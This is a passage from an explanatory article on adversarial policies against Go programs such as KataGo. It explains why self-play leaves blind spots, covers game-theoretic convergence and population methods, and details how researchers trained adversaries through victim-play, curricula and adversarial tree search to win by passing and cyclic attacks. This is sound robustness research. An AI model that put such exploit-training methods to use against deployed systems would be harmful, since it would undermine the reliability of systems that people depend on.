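GAIL reverses the original GAN's labels, so the discriminator's output D is close to 1 for the learner's actions. In each round, the learner acts in the environment, the discriminator trains to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's, and a reinforcement learning step moves the policy towards actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data Ho and Ermon tried, while a policy trained to copy recorded actions directly never got above 60% of the expert's performance.

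GAIL trains a policy against an opponent, but it matches a GAN in every row of the table. Both networks learn, and the policy succeeds when it visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, equally often. If the expert were KataGo, a perfect imitator would win about half its games against KataGo. An adversary that wins nearly all its games against KataGo must do something KataGo does not.

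Perfect imitation does not always protect a policy from attack either. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies learners that copy experts in equilibrium, meaning that no expert could gain by changing strategy alone. If the experts visit every possible state, a learner that matches their states and actions exactly is also unexploitable. If they leave some states unvisited, the learner has no examples of how to act there, and even an exact match can be about as exploitable as a policy can be. For example, a Go program could reproduce the games of two perfect players move for move but play at random everywhere else. A discriminator that saw only those games could not distinguish the program's play from theirs, yet an opponent could beat the program by making one unusual move and then playing sensibly.

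### Is AlphaGo Zero a GAN?

Dong, Wu and Zhou (2017), in *Demystifying AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo GAN*, argue that AlphaGo Zero is a GAN with a special structure. Their discriminator is AlphaGo Zero's network, applied at each position from the first move to the last. Their generator is the same network combined with tree search, which produces the self-play games. They argue that training worked so well partly because the generator is an enhanced version of the discriminator, so the two cannot become very different. They also credit the search's use of the network's output at every move, rather than a single evaluation at the end of the game. The argument is qualitative, and the paper reports no experiments.

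Self-play partly resembles generative adversarial training. It is a two-player, zero-sum optimisation, and the learner trains against an opponent that keeps changing, as a GAN's generator does. *Learning to Play* describes self-play as ordinary reinforcement learning in which a copy of the agent replaces the environment, so the opponent improves along with the learner. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) makes a similar comparison for language models that train against earlier versions of themselves, and describes the model's past policy as a replacement for the GAN's real data.

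That replacement makes the analogy fail for Go. A GAN's generator learns to imitate real data, whereas a Go program learns to beat its earlier version. Dong and colleagues themselves note that the "training data" and the "generated data" in their scheme both come from the generator, which leaves the discriminator nothing to tell apart. In AlphaGo Zero, the rules determine the true winner of every game, whatever the network predicted, and there is no distribution of correct games to match.

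Training pulls the network towards the search's choices, so the two parts that Dong and colleagues identify are also not opponents. Ideal training would leave a GAN's discriminator with an output of one half for every input, whereas an ideal value head would correctly predict the winner of every position. Developers can discard the discriminator after training, but a Go program needs its value head for every move.

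Dong and colleagues also suggest that human knowledge made AlphaGo Zero worse because prior training on human games would create a discriminator too strong for the generator to learn from. But the network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games did no self-play afterwards, so its defeat neither shows that starting from human games harms self-play nor supports the GAN account.

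## How an attack differs from self-play

Self-play and an attack on a Go program train a network in nearly the same way. In both, the network plays games using search and learns from the results. The opponent improves along with the network in self-play but stays frozen in an attack. Wang and colleagues call training against a frozen opponent "victim-play".

When a program in self-play finds a trick that beats its current version, later versions learn to avoid it, because the program plays both sides and the losing side's positions also enter the training data. Wang and colleagues therefore expect self-play to have removed most weaknesses that are easy to find. Self-play is worse at removing mistakes that both sides make. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, its owner does not defend it and the other side does not attack it. The game then ends as the network predicted,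 so the result does not correct the error. An adversary has its own network and need not make the same mistake. It needs only one such weakness, since a frozen victim will repeat the mistake whenever the adversary can create the position.

### The argument for robustness

There is still a serious argument that self-play should produce a robust program. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of it provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The argument has four premises:

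1. Go is a two-player, zero-sum game.
2. Each round of training produces a policy that does better against the current opponent.
3. Over many rounds, these improvements lead to a Nash equilibrium.
4. Nobody can exploit an equilibrium policy.

The first premise is true of Go, and the fourth depends on it. In a two-player, zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees at least the value of the game against every opponent. An equilibrium policy may do badly against opponents who follow a different equilibrium if the game has more players or their goals are not directly opposed.

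The fourth premise also implies little about a policy that is good in most but not all positions. A strong program with a single losing line can be as exploitable as a program that always resigns, as in Timbers and colleagues' chess comparison.

The second premise can hold without the program improving in general, because a version that beats the current one may do worse against some third player. AlphaGo Zero, for example, tested new networks only against the current best one when deciding whether to promote them. The third premise requires the improvements to accumulate, and in some very simple games they don't.

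### Chasing the latest opponent

A rock-paper-scissors learner that starts with rock and keeps switching to the best response to its latest policy will cycle through paper, scissors and rock forever. Each policy always beats the one before it, yet each is as exploitable as a policy can be.

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, differs from self-play only in that the learner responds to the average of all its past policies, meaning a player who picks one of them at random before each game. This table traces both methods. When two moves are equally good, the fictitious player chooses the one it did not just play.

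| Step | Response to the latest policy | Response to the average (fictitious play) | New average: rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | rock | scissors | 1/4, 2/4, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 1/6 |
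| 10 | rock | paper | 4/10, 3/10, 3/10 | 1/10 |

At step 4, for example, the learner faces an average of one third rock and two thirds paper. Scissors earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 against it. Paper earns the same, but the learner has just played paper, so it chooses scissors. After 100 steps, the average's exploitability has fallen to 0.01. The individual policies never converge, and each is a single move that anyone can beat.

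Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the exploitability of the average policy in fictitious play tends to zero in two-player, zero-sum games, though convergence can be slow and every step requires a full best response. Ordinary self-play, in which a learner gradually adjusts its policy towards whatever works against itself, has no such guarantee, and in games with hidden information its policies generally cycle, diverge or change chaotically.

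AlphaGo Zero's training was not fictitious play. The finished program used its latest network instead of a mixture of past ones. Its training data spanned about 20 rounds, but in each game one version played against itself, so the newest network got no direct practice against older ones.

### Transitive and cyclic games

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out when chasing the latest opponent succeeds. Let φ(v, w) measure how well agent v does against agent w, with a positive number for a win. In a transitive game, every agent has a rating f, and

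φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, anything that raises an agent's rating helps it against every opponent, so beating the latest version is progress. In a cyclic game, each agent's results average zero over all opponents, so gains against some come with losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

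Their "disc game" is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point (v₁, v₂) on a disc, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

The agent at the centre ties with everyone. Any other agent (v₁, v₂) improves fastest against a copy of itself by moving in the direction (v₂, −v₁), at right angles to the line from the centre. A step of η(v₂, −v₁) produces a new agent that beats the old one by η(v₁² + v₂²) and lies √(1 + η²) times as far from the centre. Exploitability is proportional to that distance. Unless the agent reaches the edge of the disc first, a hundred steps with η = 0.1 raise exploitability by about 64%, even though each new agent beats its predecessor.

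Balduzzi and colleagues also tested self-play on two strongly cyclic games. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. Self-play did worse than three methods that trained against a population of agents. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, instead of only the last, the collection slightly outperformed two of those methods in Blotto. Self-play had apparently produced useful strategies that the last agent no longer used.

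A set of agents can also look transitive because one member of a cycle is missing. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is better. Similarly, KataGo's results against human players suggest a simple ranking, and the cycle appears only when the adversary is included.

### Networks and unvisited positions

Go players, unlike rock-paper-scissors players, move in turn and see the whole board, so they don't need to randomise. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) notes that in such games, picking the move with the best value is enough. A program that stored a separate value for every position could in principle work backwards from finished games until every value was correct. The convergence argument would then hold for Go without averaging.

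Real programs use a network instead of a table, and the network computes its output for all positions from the same weights. An update that corrects one position also changes others, sometimes for the worse. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, that uses search during play to adjust the policy for the current decision alone. The search can safely make larger adjustments than training does, partly because it doesn't change the policy for other decisions.

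In self-play, the program also sees only the positions that its own moves lead to. AlphaGo Zero's random noise widens the range of positions, but mostly by one unusual move at a time. If a plan requires ten moves, each of which the program would play 1% of the time, the whole sequence occurs about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. But an adversary can learn to play all ten in every game. The stone formations that the strongest attack on KataGo relies on were also rare in KataGo's training games.

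Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured a related problem, in which agents that learn together overfit to one another. They trained several groups separately and then mixed agents from different groups. The overfitting was more severe when the agents could see less of their surroundings. To prepare for unfamiliar opponents, Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces while they trained it. They did this to help it cope with positions that people reach but the program itself does not.

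### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

Self-play would be safer if cycles mattered only among weak players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that this is roughly true of the games people enjoy. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that level. The spinning top is widest somewhere in the middle and narrows towards the best players and towards the worst, who lose to everyone.

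*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves that the middle of the top, which represents strategies of intermediate skill, can be extremely wide. Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, every strategy has an identity number, which it signals by where it places its first stones on its own half of the board. Each strategy then looks up which of the two is supposed to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. No sensible player would do this, so the proof doesn't show whether such cycles exist among strong players.

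The evidence for narrowing came from experiments on several games, including Go on tiny boards such as three by three. For each game, the researchers created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. They found the mixture of players that forms an equilibrium, called the players in it the top cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling strength. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in human games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

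This hypothesis suggests that a program as strong as KataGo should take part in few cycles, and Wang and colleagues contrast that with the cycle between their adversary, KataGo and amateur players. In the strictest version of the hypothesis, players fall into layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. A cycle then has to fit inside a single layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as the amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues say that real games are not so orderly, but their looser clustering also groups these three players together, because the equilibrium mixture includes all of them.

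The attacks show that beating every ordinary opponent does not make a program nearly unexploitable, but they do not refute the whole spinning-top picture. A perfect player never loses on average if the players take each colour equally often, so it cannot belong to a cycle, and the tip of the top must be narrow. KataGo may be much further from the tip than its results against people suggest. A few adversaries also cannot show whether cycles become rarer as skill increases, since that would require comparing skill levels.

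The experiments could easily have missed such a cycle, since none of the sampled players had trained to exploit another. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warned that a learning algorithm trained to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to beat them. They suggested that non-transitivity might cause more trouble for learning algorithms than for people.

### Methods between self-play and attack

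Several training methods use a frozen opponent, as an attack does, but they aim to improve the player under attack. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk, hop or swim while a second agent pushed them. They call this agent an adversary, although its purpose is to make the robot stronger. First the pushing agent stays frozen while the robot learns. Then the robot stays frozen while the pushing agent learns to make it fail, which amounts to a short attack. The two phases alternate because a robot trained against a fixed set of pushes could overfit to them.

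Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. In all four of the harder tasks, the robots did better on average than robots trained without an opponent, even when nothing pushed them. But the method does not guarantee a worst-case result, because training the robot and its opponent in turn may never reach the underlying game's equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) traces the difficulty to the irregular shape of the objective, which is a problem for every optimisation method.

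AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league. Its main agents played against themselves and against frozen copies of earlier league members. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Frozen copies of the exploiters then joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them. An exploiter is much like an adversary in an attack, except that its targets keep learning.

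Czarnecki and colleagues proved that if the training population contains an entire cluster of the kind described above, any new agent that beats the whole population belongs to a better cluster. This helps explain why a league might work. But nobody can tell how large the clusters are in a game like StarCraft or Go, so the people training a league can't know when it has covered one.

Lanctot and colleagues turned the use of populations into a general method, policy-space response oracles:

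1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies.
3. Freeze the mixture and train a new policy against it.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat.

Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the learner that cycles through strategies, and equal weights give fictitious play. Taking the weights from an equilibrium of the table gives double oracle, an older algorithm. An attack on KataGo uses only step 3, training a policy against one network that has all the weight.

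Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player, zero-sum game if every new policy is an exact best response, but in the worst case, such as rock-paper-scissors, it has to list every strategy first. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, and Go has far too many strategies to list. The new policies also learn nothing about situations that no strategy in the equilibrium mixture reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the population at least a small chance of being the opponent.

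Counterfactual regret minimization, the standard way to compute equilibria in games such as poker, does not hold any player's policy fixed. An action's regret is how much better it would have done than the action played. A player who loses with rock against paper scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so the regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. A common rule then plays each action in proportion to its accumulated regret, which here means scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third. The algorithm keeps a separate tally of regrets for every situation that a player can distinguish. In a two-player, zero-sum game, the players' average policies converge to an equilibrium, but their latest policies need not. This guarantee applies when the algorithm keeps a complete table of regrets. Rudolph and colleagues describe how versions with neural networks struggle with noisy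 feedback or with covering enough of the game.

Perolat and colleagues wanted the latest policy itself to converge. Their Stratego program, DeepNash, also learns by self-play, but what it freezes is a reference policy, ρ. If a player takes action *a* and the opponent takes action *b*, the player's reward r becomes

r − η log(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) + η log(π′(*b*)/ρ′(*b*))

Here π and π′ are the two players' current policies. A player's reward falls when it chooses an action more often than the reference policy does, and rises when its opponent does so. With η = 0.2, raising an action's probability from the reference's 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the player's reward by about 0.09 each time it takes that action. This penalty damps the cycling, so the players' policies settle at a stable point. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

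For small games in table form, the successive stable points provably converge to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash uses a neural network and only approximates these steps. Perolat and colleagues report that it reaches an approximate equilibrium in Stratego, but they could not check this by computing a best response, which is intractable for Stratego. Their evidence is that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players and more than 97% of its games against other programs.

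Elaborate methods may not be necessary. Rudolph and colleagues computed exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, all tiny compared with Go. One was a form of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. In 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimization did not outperform general-purpose learning algorithms in self-play, and neither did DeepNash's algorithm. The general-purpose algorithms limited the size of each update and rewarded randomness, which has much the same effect as DeepNash's penalty.

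Sokota and colleagues used the same approach in their Stratego program, Ataraxos. Training starts with large updates and a strong push towards randomness, then gradually reduces both. When the push faded too quickly, the program often became easy to exploit. The finished program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, who knew that it would not adapt to him. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and won one game and drew four. This tested a frozen policy more seriously than ordinary matches do, but an adversary can play far more than 20 games in training.

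*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar results with a simple form of self-play in a strategy game with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It played better with a running average of its network's weights than with the latest weights. Averaging weights resembles fictitious play, which averages policies, but does not have the same guarantee.

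### Choosing where self-play starts

Another way to reach neglected positions is to start games there. KataGo already begins some self-play games from varied positions, either by playing several random moves first or by slightly altering positions from earlier games. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose the positions that the program judged worst. They also use the word "regret", but for a different quantity: the average of

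(V − z)²

over the rest of the game, where V is the program's forecast at each position and z is the result. A program that expects 0.9 throughout and then loses, for a result of −1, has a regret of 1.9² = 3.61.

The method stores high-regret positions and starts half of all self-play games from them. Some come from finished games, while others appeared only in the search, so an extra network estimates which of the latter are likely to have high regret. In 9x9 Go, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 when they left it.

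Tsai and colleagues also continued training a strong network that already won 69.3% of its nine-by-nine games against a KataGo network of the same size. Their method raised the win rate to 78.2%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary training and 69.2% for an earlier method that picks stored positions at random. These figures measure strength against an ordinary opponent, and that strength can rise without any change in exploitability.

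This kind of regret also misses mistakes that both sides share. The program's forecasts then come true, so the regret is close to zero and the position is unlikely to enter the store.

Varying the opponent as well could expose some of these mistakes. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, which keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments in which the learner does badly against it. In tests with laser tag and car racing, the hardest combination was not always the hardest opponent in the hardest environment. Varying the opponent helps only if some opponent in the population can exploit the mistake, and past versions of the learner may have the same blind spot.

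## How an adversary is trained against a Go program

Wang and colleagues built their attack by modifying KataGo's own training program. They kept its basic loop but changed the opponent, the choice of training data and how the search predicts the opponent's replies. They used this method to train two adversaries. The passing adversary tricks KataGo into ending the game too early, and the cyclic adversary captures a large ring of stones.

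### Victim-play

Each round of victim-play has three steps:

1. The adversary plays many games against a frozen copy of the victim. It uses 600 visits per move, about as many as KataGo has used in self-play, while the researchers set the victim's visits separately.
2. The training program stores the positions in which the adversary was to move, along with its search results and the outcome of the game. It discards the victim's turns.
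3. The adversary's network trains on the stored positions, and the updated network plays the next games.

If the training data included the victim's turns, the adversary would come to play more like KataGo, because its policy head learns to predict the moves in that data.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, while its victim, the 2022 KataGo network, has 40. The smaller network needs about a forty-eighth of the computation to evaluate a position. Wang and colleagues also switched off several features that make KataGo versatile, such as handicap games and random changes to the komi. An updated network replaces the old one without having to win a test match first.

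The adversary's training starts from random weights, partly because gray-box access rules out copying the victim's weights. Wang and colleagues also argue that a random network, which has not yet learned what good play is, is more likely to explore odd strategies than to become a slightly stronger version of KataGo.

The starting weights can influence which weakness the adversary finds. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, starting from an early KataGo network, against a version of KataGo that they had barred from passing early. The adversary learned to set up a seki, a standoff in which neither side should move. That version of KataGo had to move anyway and lost its stones. The same adversary lost to ordinary KataGo, which could pass.

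Tseng and colleagues later saved computation by starting new adversaries from old ones. They also copied the old adversary's training data, because a network trained on only a little new data tends to overfit. To find different attacks, they started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings. One adversary trained from that version found a new attack that doesn't use a ring, but another, trained against a different victim, learned a ring attack again.

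### Starting with easier opponents

An adversary that starts with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong program, so it learns very little from wins and losses alone. KataGo's extra training targets help because they also record which points the adversary owned at the end of a lost game and how much it lost by, so it can learn something about the game before it ever wins.

The other remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult opponents. Wang and colleagues moved the adversary on to a stronger KataGo network whenever its win rate exceeded a threshold. The passing adversary's curriculum had six KataGo networks, all playing without search, and a threshold of 50%.

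The cyclic adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. The first opponent was an early KataGo network the same size as the adversary's. The next ten stages, also without search, progressed to the 2022 KataGo network. The victim kept that network for the remaining stages while its visits rose from 2 to 131,072, roughly doubling at each stage. From the two-visit stage onwards, the adversary had to win more than 75% of its games to advance.

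The later stages take a lot of computation because the amount needed per game rises in proportion to the victim's visits. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but used 14% as much computation.

An adversary's strategy changes during training. Early on, the cyclic adversary could beat the weakest network in its curriculum, but the same play did poorly against later networks. For much of its training, the passing adversary won more than 90% of games against both the first and last networks in its curriculum, but by the end it won only about 22% against the first. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions of KataGo have different weaknesses.

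### Adversarial tree search

An adversary that used ordinary tree search would model KataGo's replies as the moves the adversary would play, so it could miss moves that work only because KataGo answers them badly.

Suppose the adversary can choose between two moves. One sets a trap, which wins if the victim replies wrongly and loses if it replies correctly. This victim gets it wrong nine times in ten. The other move is safe and wins three times in ten. An ordinary search that finds the correct reply assumes that the victim will play it, so it values the trap at 0 and chooses the safe move. A search that knows the victim's habits values the trap at

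0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

and chooses the trap. It would do so even if the trap needed several mistakes in a row. With a 90% chance of each mistake, five in a row happen 59% of the time, and the trap remains the better choice for up to eleven.

Wang and colleagues call their version of this idea adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. When a simulation reaches a position with the victim to move, the search gives that position to the victim's network and draws a reply at random from the resulting probabilities. When the adversary is to move, the search picks the move *a* with the highest value of

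Q(*a*) + α · P(*a*) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(*a*))

This is the ordinary selection formula with weights in place of visit counts and α in place of c. P(*a*) comes from the adversary's network. S(*a*) is the total weight of the positions examined after move *a*, and Q(*a*) is their weighted average value. S is the total weight of the current position and the positions examined after it, so subtracting 1 removes the current position's weight.

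The weights are:

| Position in the search tree | Weight |
|---|---|
| Adversary to move | 1 |
| Victim to move, game finished | 1 |
| Victim to move, game unfinished | 0 |

The zero keeps out value estimates for a kind of position that the adversary's network never trains on, since victim-play discards the victim's turns.

In the trap example, suppose 20 simulations have continued past the trap to one of the victim's replies, and that each reply settles the game. About 18 of them draw the wrong reply, worth +1, and 2 draw the right one, worth −1. The position between the trap and the reply has the victim to move, so it counts for nothing, and

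Q(trap) = (18 − 2) / 20 = 0.8

On a scale from −1 to +1, this is the same as winning 90% of the time. The safe move has a value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. As the search continues, most simulations go to the trap. The adversary then chooses its move according to these weights, much as KataGo does with visit counts.

### How accurately to predict the victim

When the adversary's search samples the victim's moves from the victim's network, it models a victim that plays without search. A victim that does search may avoid the trap. If search reduces the victim's error rate from 90% to 20%, the trap wins only 20% of the time and the safe move is better, but the adversary's search still values the trap at 0.9.

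Wang and colleagues tested three versions of adversarial search, which predict the victim with increasing accuracy:

| Version | How it predicts a reply | Accuracy | Cost of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (A-MCTS-S) | Draws from the victim's network | Nearly exact for a victim without search | One network evaluation |
| Symmetry-averaging (A-MCTS-S++) | Averages the network's output over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does, then draws from it | Exact for a victim without search | Up to eight evaluations |
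| Recursive (A-MCTS-R) | Runs the victim's own search | Exact apart from randomness in the search | As many evaluations as the victim has visits |

The recursive version quickly becomes impractical. If the adversary examines 600 positions and the victim has 4,096 visits, predicting the victim at every step could take about 2.5 million evaluations for one move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained both adversaries with the sampling version. Symmetry-averaging did no better than sampling in their tests against a victim with 4,096 visits.

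Predicting the victim's replies more accurately greatly helped the passing adversary, which had trained only against victims without search. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with the sampling version and 88% with the recursive version. Giving the sampling version more visits did not help, because the deeper search still relied on wrong predictions of KataGo's replies. The attack itself nearly stopped working once KataGo had 16 visits, when even the recursive version won only 8% of games.

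The fully trained cyclic adversary gained nothing from recursive search against victims with up to 128 visits, because it already did so well with sampling. Sampling draws the victim's replies as if the victim did not search, but training probably made up for much of this inaccuracy. The adversary's value head learned from the results of real games, in which the victim did search. If a trap kept failing, the value head could learn to rate the positions leading to it lower.

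Running only part of the victim's search may be a useful compromise. Wang and colleagues examined 50 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo with a million visits. The adversary lost nine games, and in five of those losses it had thrown away a winning position. They replayed the adversary's decision in those five positions using recursive search. The adversary found a correct move in two positions when it predicted KataGo's moves with 10 visits, in three with 100 visits, and in all five with 100,000. At 100 visits, the predictions add about 60,000 evaluations per move, far fewer than the victim's million. However, the researchers chose these positions because sampling had failed there, and five positions cannot show how much the overall win rate would rise.

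Another proposed method trains a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves the victim plays after searching. This would take no more computation during a game than sampling, but copying the network requires access to its weights.

### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues independently developed a similar method, approximate best response, to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Their learner also trains against a frozen opponent and uses that opponent's policy to predict replies during its search. In Go, they attacked an unreleased replica of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The search drew replies from the replica's policy head, as in the sampling version of A-MCTS, although the replica itself used 800 simulations per move in the games.

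The method also applies to games with hidden information. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, so the search calculates the probability of each possible hand from the opponent's policy and its actions so far. Go has no hidden information, so this step is unnecessary.

Timbers and colleagues checked the method in small games, where a computer can find the exact best response. Against partly trained opponents in seven such games, it achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability. They also compared two players of a small poker game, one that always folded and one that had trained briefly. Both had an exploitability of about 1, but the learning curves showed that the method took longer to learn to exploit the trained one.

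In Go, the attack was first trained directly against two versions of the replica at 800 simulations. One had learned to predict final results, as AlphaZero does, and the other had learned partly from its own later forecasts. The second version won about 77% of its games against the first, but the attack beat it in about 40% of games, compared with only 20% against the first.

These win rates are a poor measure of how exploitable the two versions were, because a better training schedule produced much higher ones. Timbers and colleagues started again with the replica using one simulation per move, raised the number in steps to 800, and reported win rates of around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the detailed results as a 90% win rate against the replica without search and 65% against it with 800 simulations per move.

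Timbers and colleagues' curriculum changed only the amount of search, whereas Wang and colleagues' also moved through different networks. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack by repairing KataGo after their first successful attack and then attacking it again. Other people can check their results because KataGo is public, but nobody outside DeepMind can test the replica, which has no record against human players. Wang and colleagues compared the replica indirectly with other programs and estimated that, with 800 visits, it plays at a level anywhere from about the top 300 human players to slightly above the best.

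### What the method needs

**Queries to the victim's network.** Adversarial search may query the victim's network hundreds of times before each move, so a program that returns only its chosen moves, or limits how often people can use it, is much harder to attack this way. An attacker who sees only the victim's moves can train an imitation of it, or request a move in the same position many times and count how often it chooses each one. Timbers and colleagues point out that a poor prediction of the victim weakens the lower bound on exploitability but does not make it wrong.

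Search also matters after training. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary that won 81% of games against a hardened KataGo network with 512 visits, but 13% when the adversary played without search. Removing search takes away both the victim's predicted replies and the adversary's ability to look ahead, so the drop does not show how much querying the victim contributes on its own.

Training an adversary takes many games. The passing adversary needed about 92,000 and the cyclic adversary about a million. Timbers and colleagues used roughly 130 of Google's specialised AI chips for each experiment. An attacker who can play only a few games has to guess a strategy. Wang and colleagues tried four simple scripts, including one that copies the opponent's moves in mirror image. The best, which plays random moves as near the edge as possible, won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 KataGo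 network without search. None of the scripts worked well once KataGo searched with 4 visits.

The search for difficult football situations that Samvelyan describes, called MADRID, avoids the cost of victim-play because it does not train an adversary.

Long training also gives researchers many versions of an adversary to choose from, which can make an attack look better than it is. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes an attacker trained against a frozen copy of ByteRL, a program for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. The attacker's win rate peaked at 97.0% but averaged 90.1% over the last five measurements. An attacker can keep the best version, but the highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the version they chose of each adversary in about a thousand games, compared with 50 for each version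 during training.

An adversary is easier to train against a victim that does not change, because changes to the victim's network make the adversary's predictions less accurate and may remove the weakness it exploits. Tseng and colleagues alternated between retraining a KataGo network against the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat it again. With at least 16 visits, each retrained network usually beat the adversary it had trained against. The adversary could often recover, but over the whole experiment its training took 18 times as much computation as the victim's. The researchers suggest, but did not test, defences that update the victim during an attack. An attacker who can save a copy of the victim can still train against that copy, but the attack may not work on the updated version.

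In Go, the players' goals are directly opposed, so the adversary can make the victim lose only by winning. In a game where both players can do well, the adversary can achieve a meaningless success by ruining the game for both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* gives an example from a game in which players collect coins. An ordinary adversary collected none, which reduced every victim's score to zero. A modified attack that discouraged such sabotage found a real weakness in one victim, which had learned to expect that the two players would always move around each other clockwise. That victim scored 240 against itself but only 4.6 against the adversary.

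## The passing attack and the cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues found the passing attack first. They then barred KataGo from passing early and ran the training again, which produced the cyclic attack.

### A corner and a few stray stones

In a typical passing game, the adversary walls off one corner and leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, apart from some weak stones it scatters there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, which would give it a decisive victory, according to *Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website. Instead KataGo passes, the adversary passes in turn, and the game ends with the stray stones still on the board.

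An invented position shows how this affects the score. The adversary plays Black. Its stones and the empty points they enclose cover 110 points in one corner, and it has 20 more stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo plays White and has 70 stones outside the corner. The other 161 points are empty, and each empty area they form borders stones of both colours.

| Scoring | Black | White, with 6.5 komi | Result |
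|---|---|---|---|
| Board as it stands | 110 + 20 = 130 | 70 + 6.5 = 76.5 | Black wins by 53.5 |
| Players remove the 20 dead stones | 110 | 70 + 20 + 161 + 6.5 = 257.5 | White wins by 147.5 |

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) shows a game in which even fewer stones, three black ones, make all the empty space outside the corner neutral.

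KataGo's modified rules remove dead stones only inside pass-alive territory. When KataGo passes in these games, the groups around the stray stones are not yet pass-alive. If KataGo never answered, the stray stones could still live, so the rules leave them on the board.

### Why KataGo passes

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games between the passing adversary and the 2022 KataGo network without search. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and played on and won in the other three. After KataGo's final move in every game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The value head predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. Passing would be sensible with such a lead, so the mistake is in the estimate.

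A neural network can evaluate these positions correctly. Near the end of the game, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the final score with a typical error of less than 2 points, compared with about 223 for KataGo. The adversary's network had the advantage of training on games like these. The researchers conjecture that KataGo misjudges these positions because they look very different from the ones in its self-play games.

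The researchers also tested whether any strange play could beat KataGo. They tried simple scripts, such as one that played random moves near the edge. The scripts' wins usually came from the komi, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. But an earlier KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game when it played without search against the edge script and another that played random moves anywhere on the board.

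### A small search is enough to stop it

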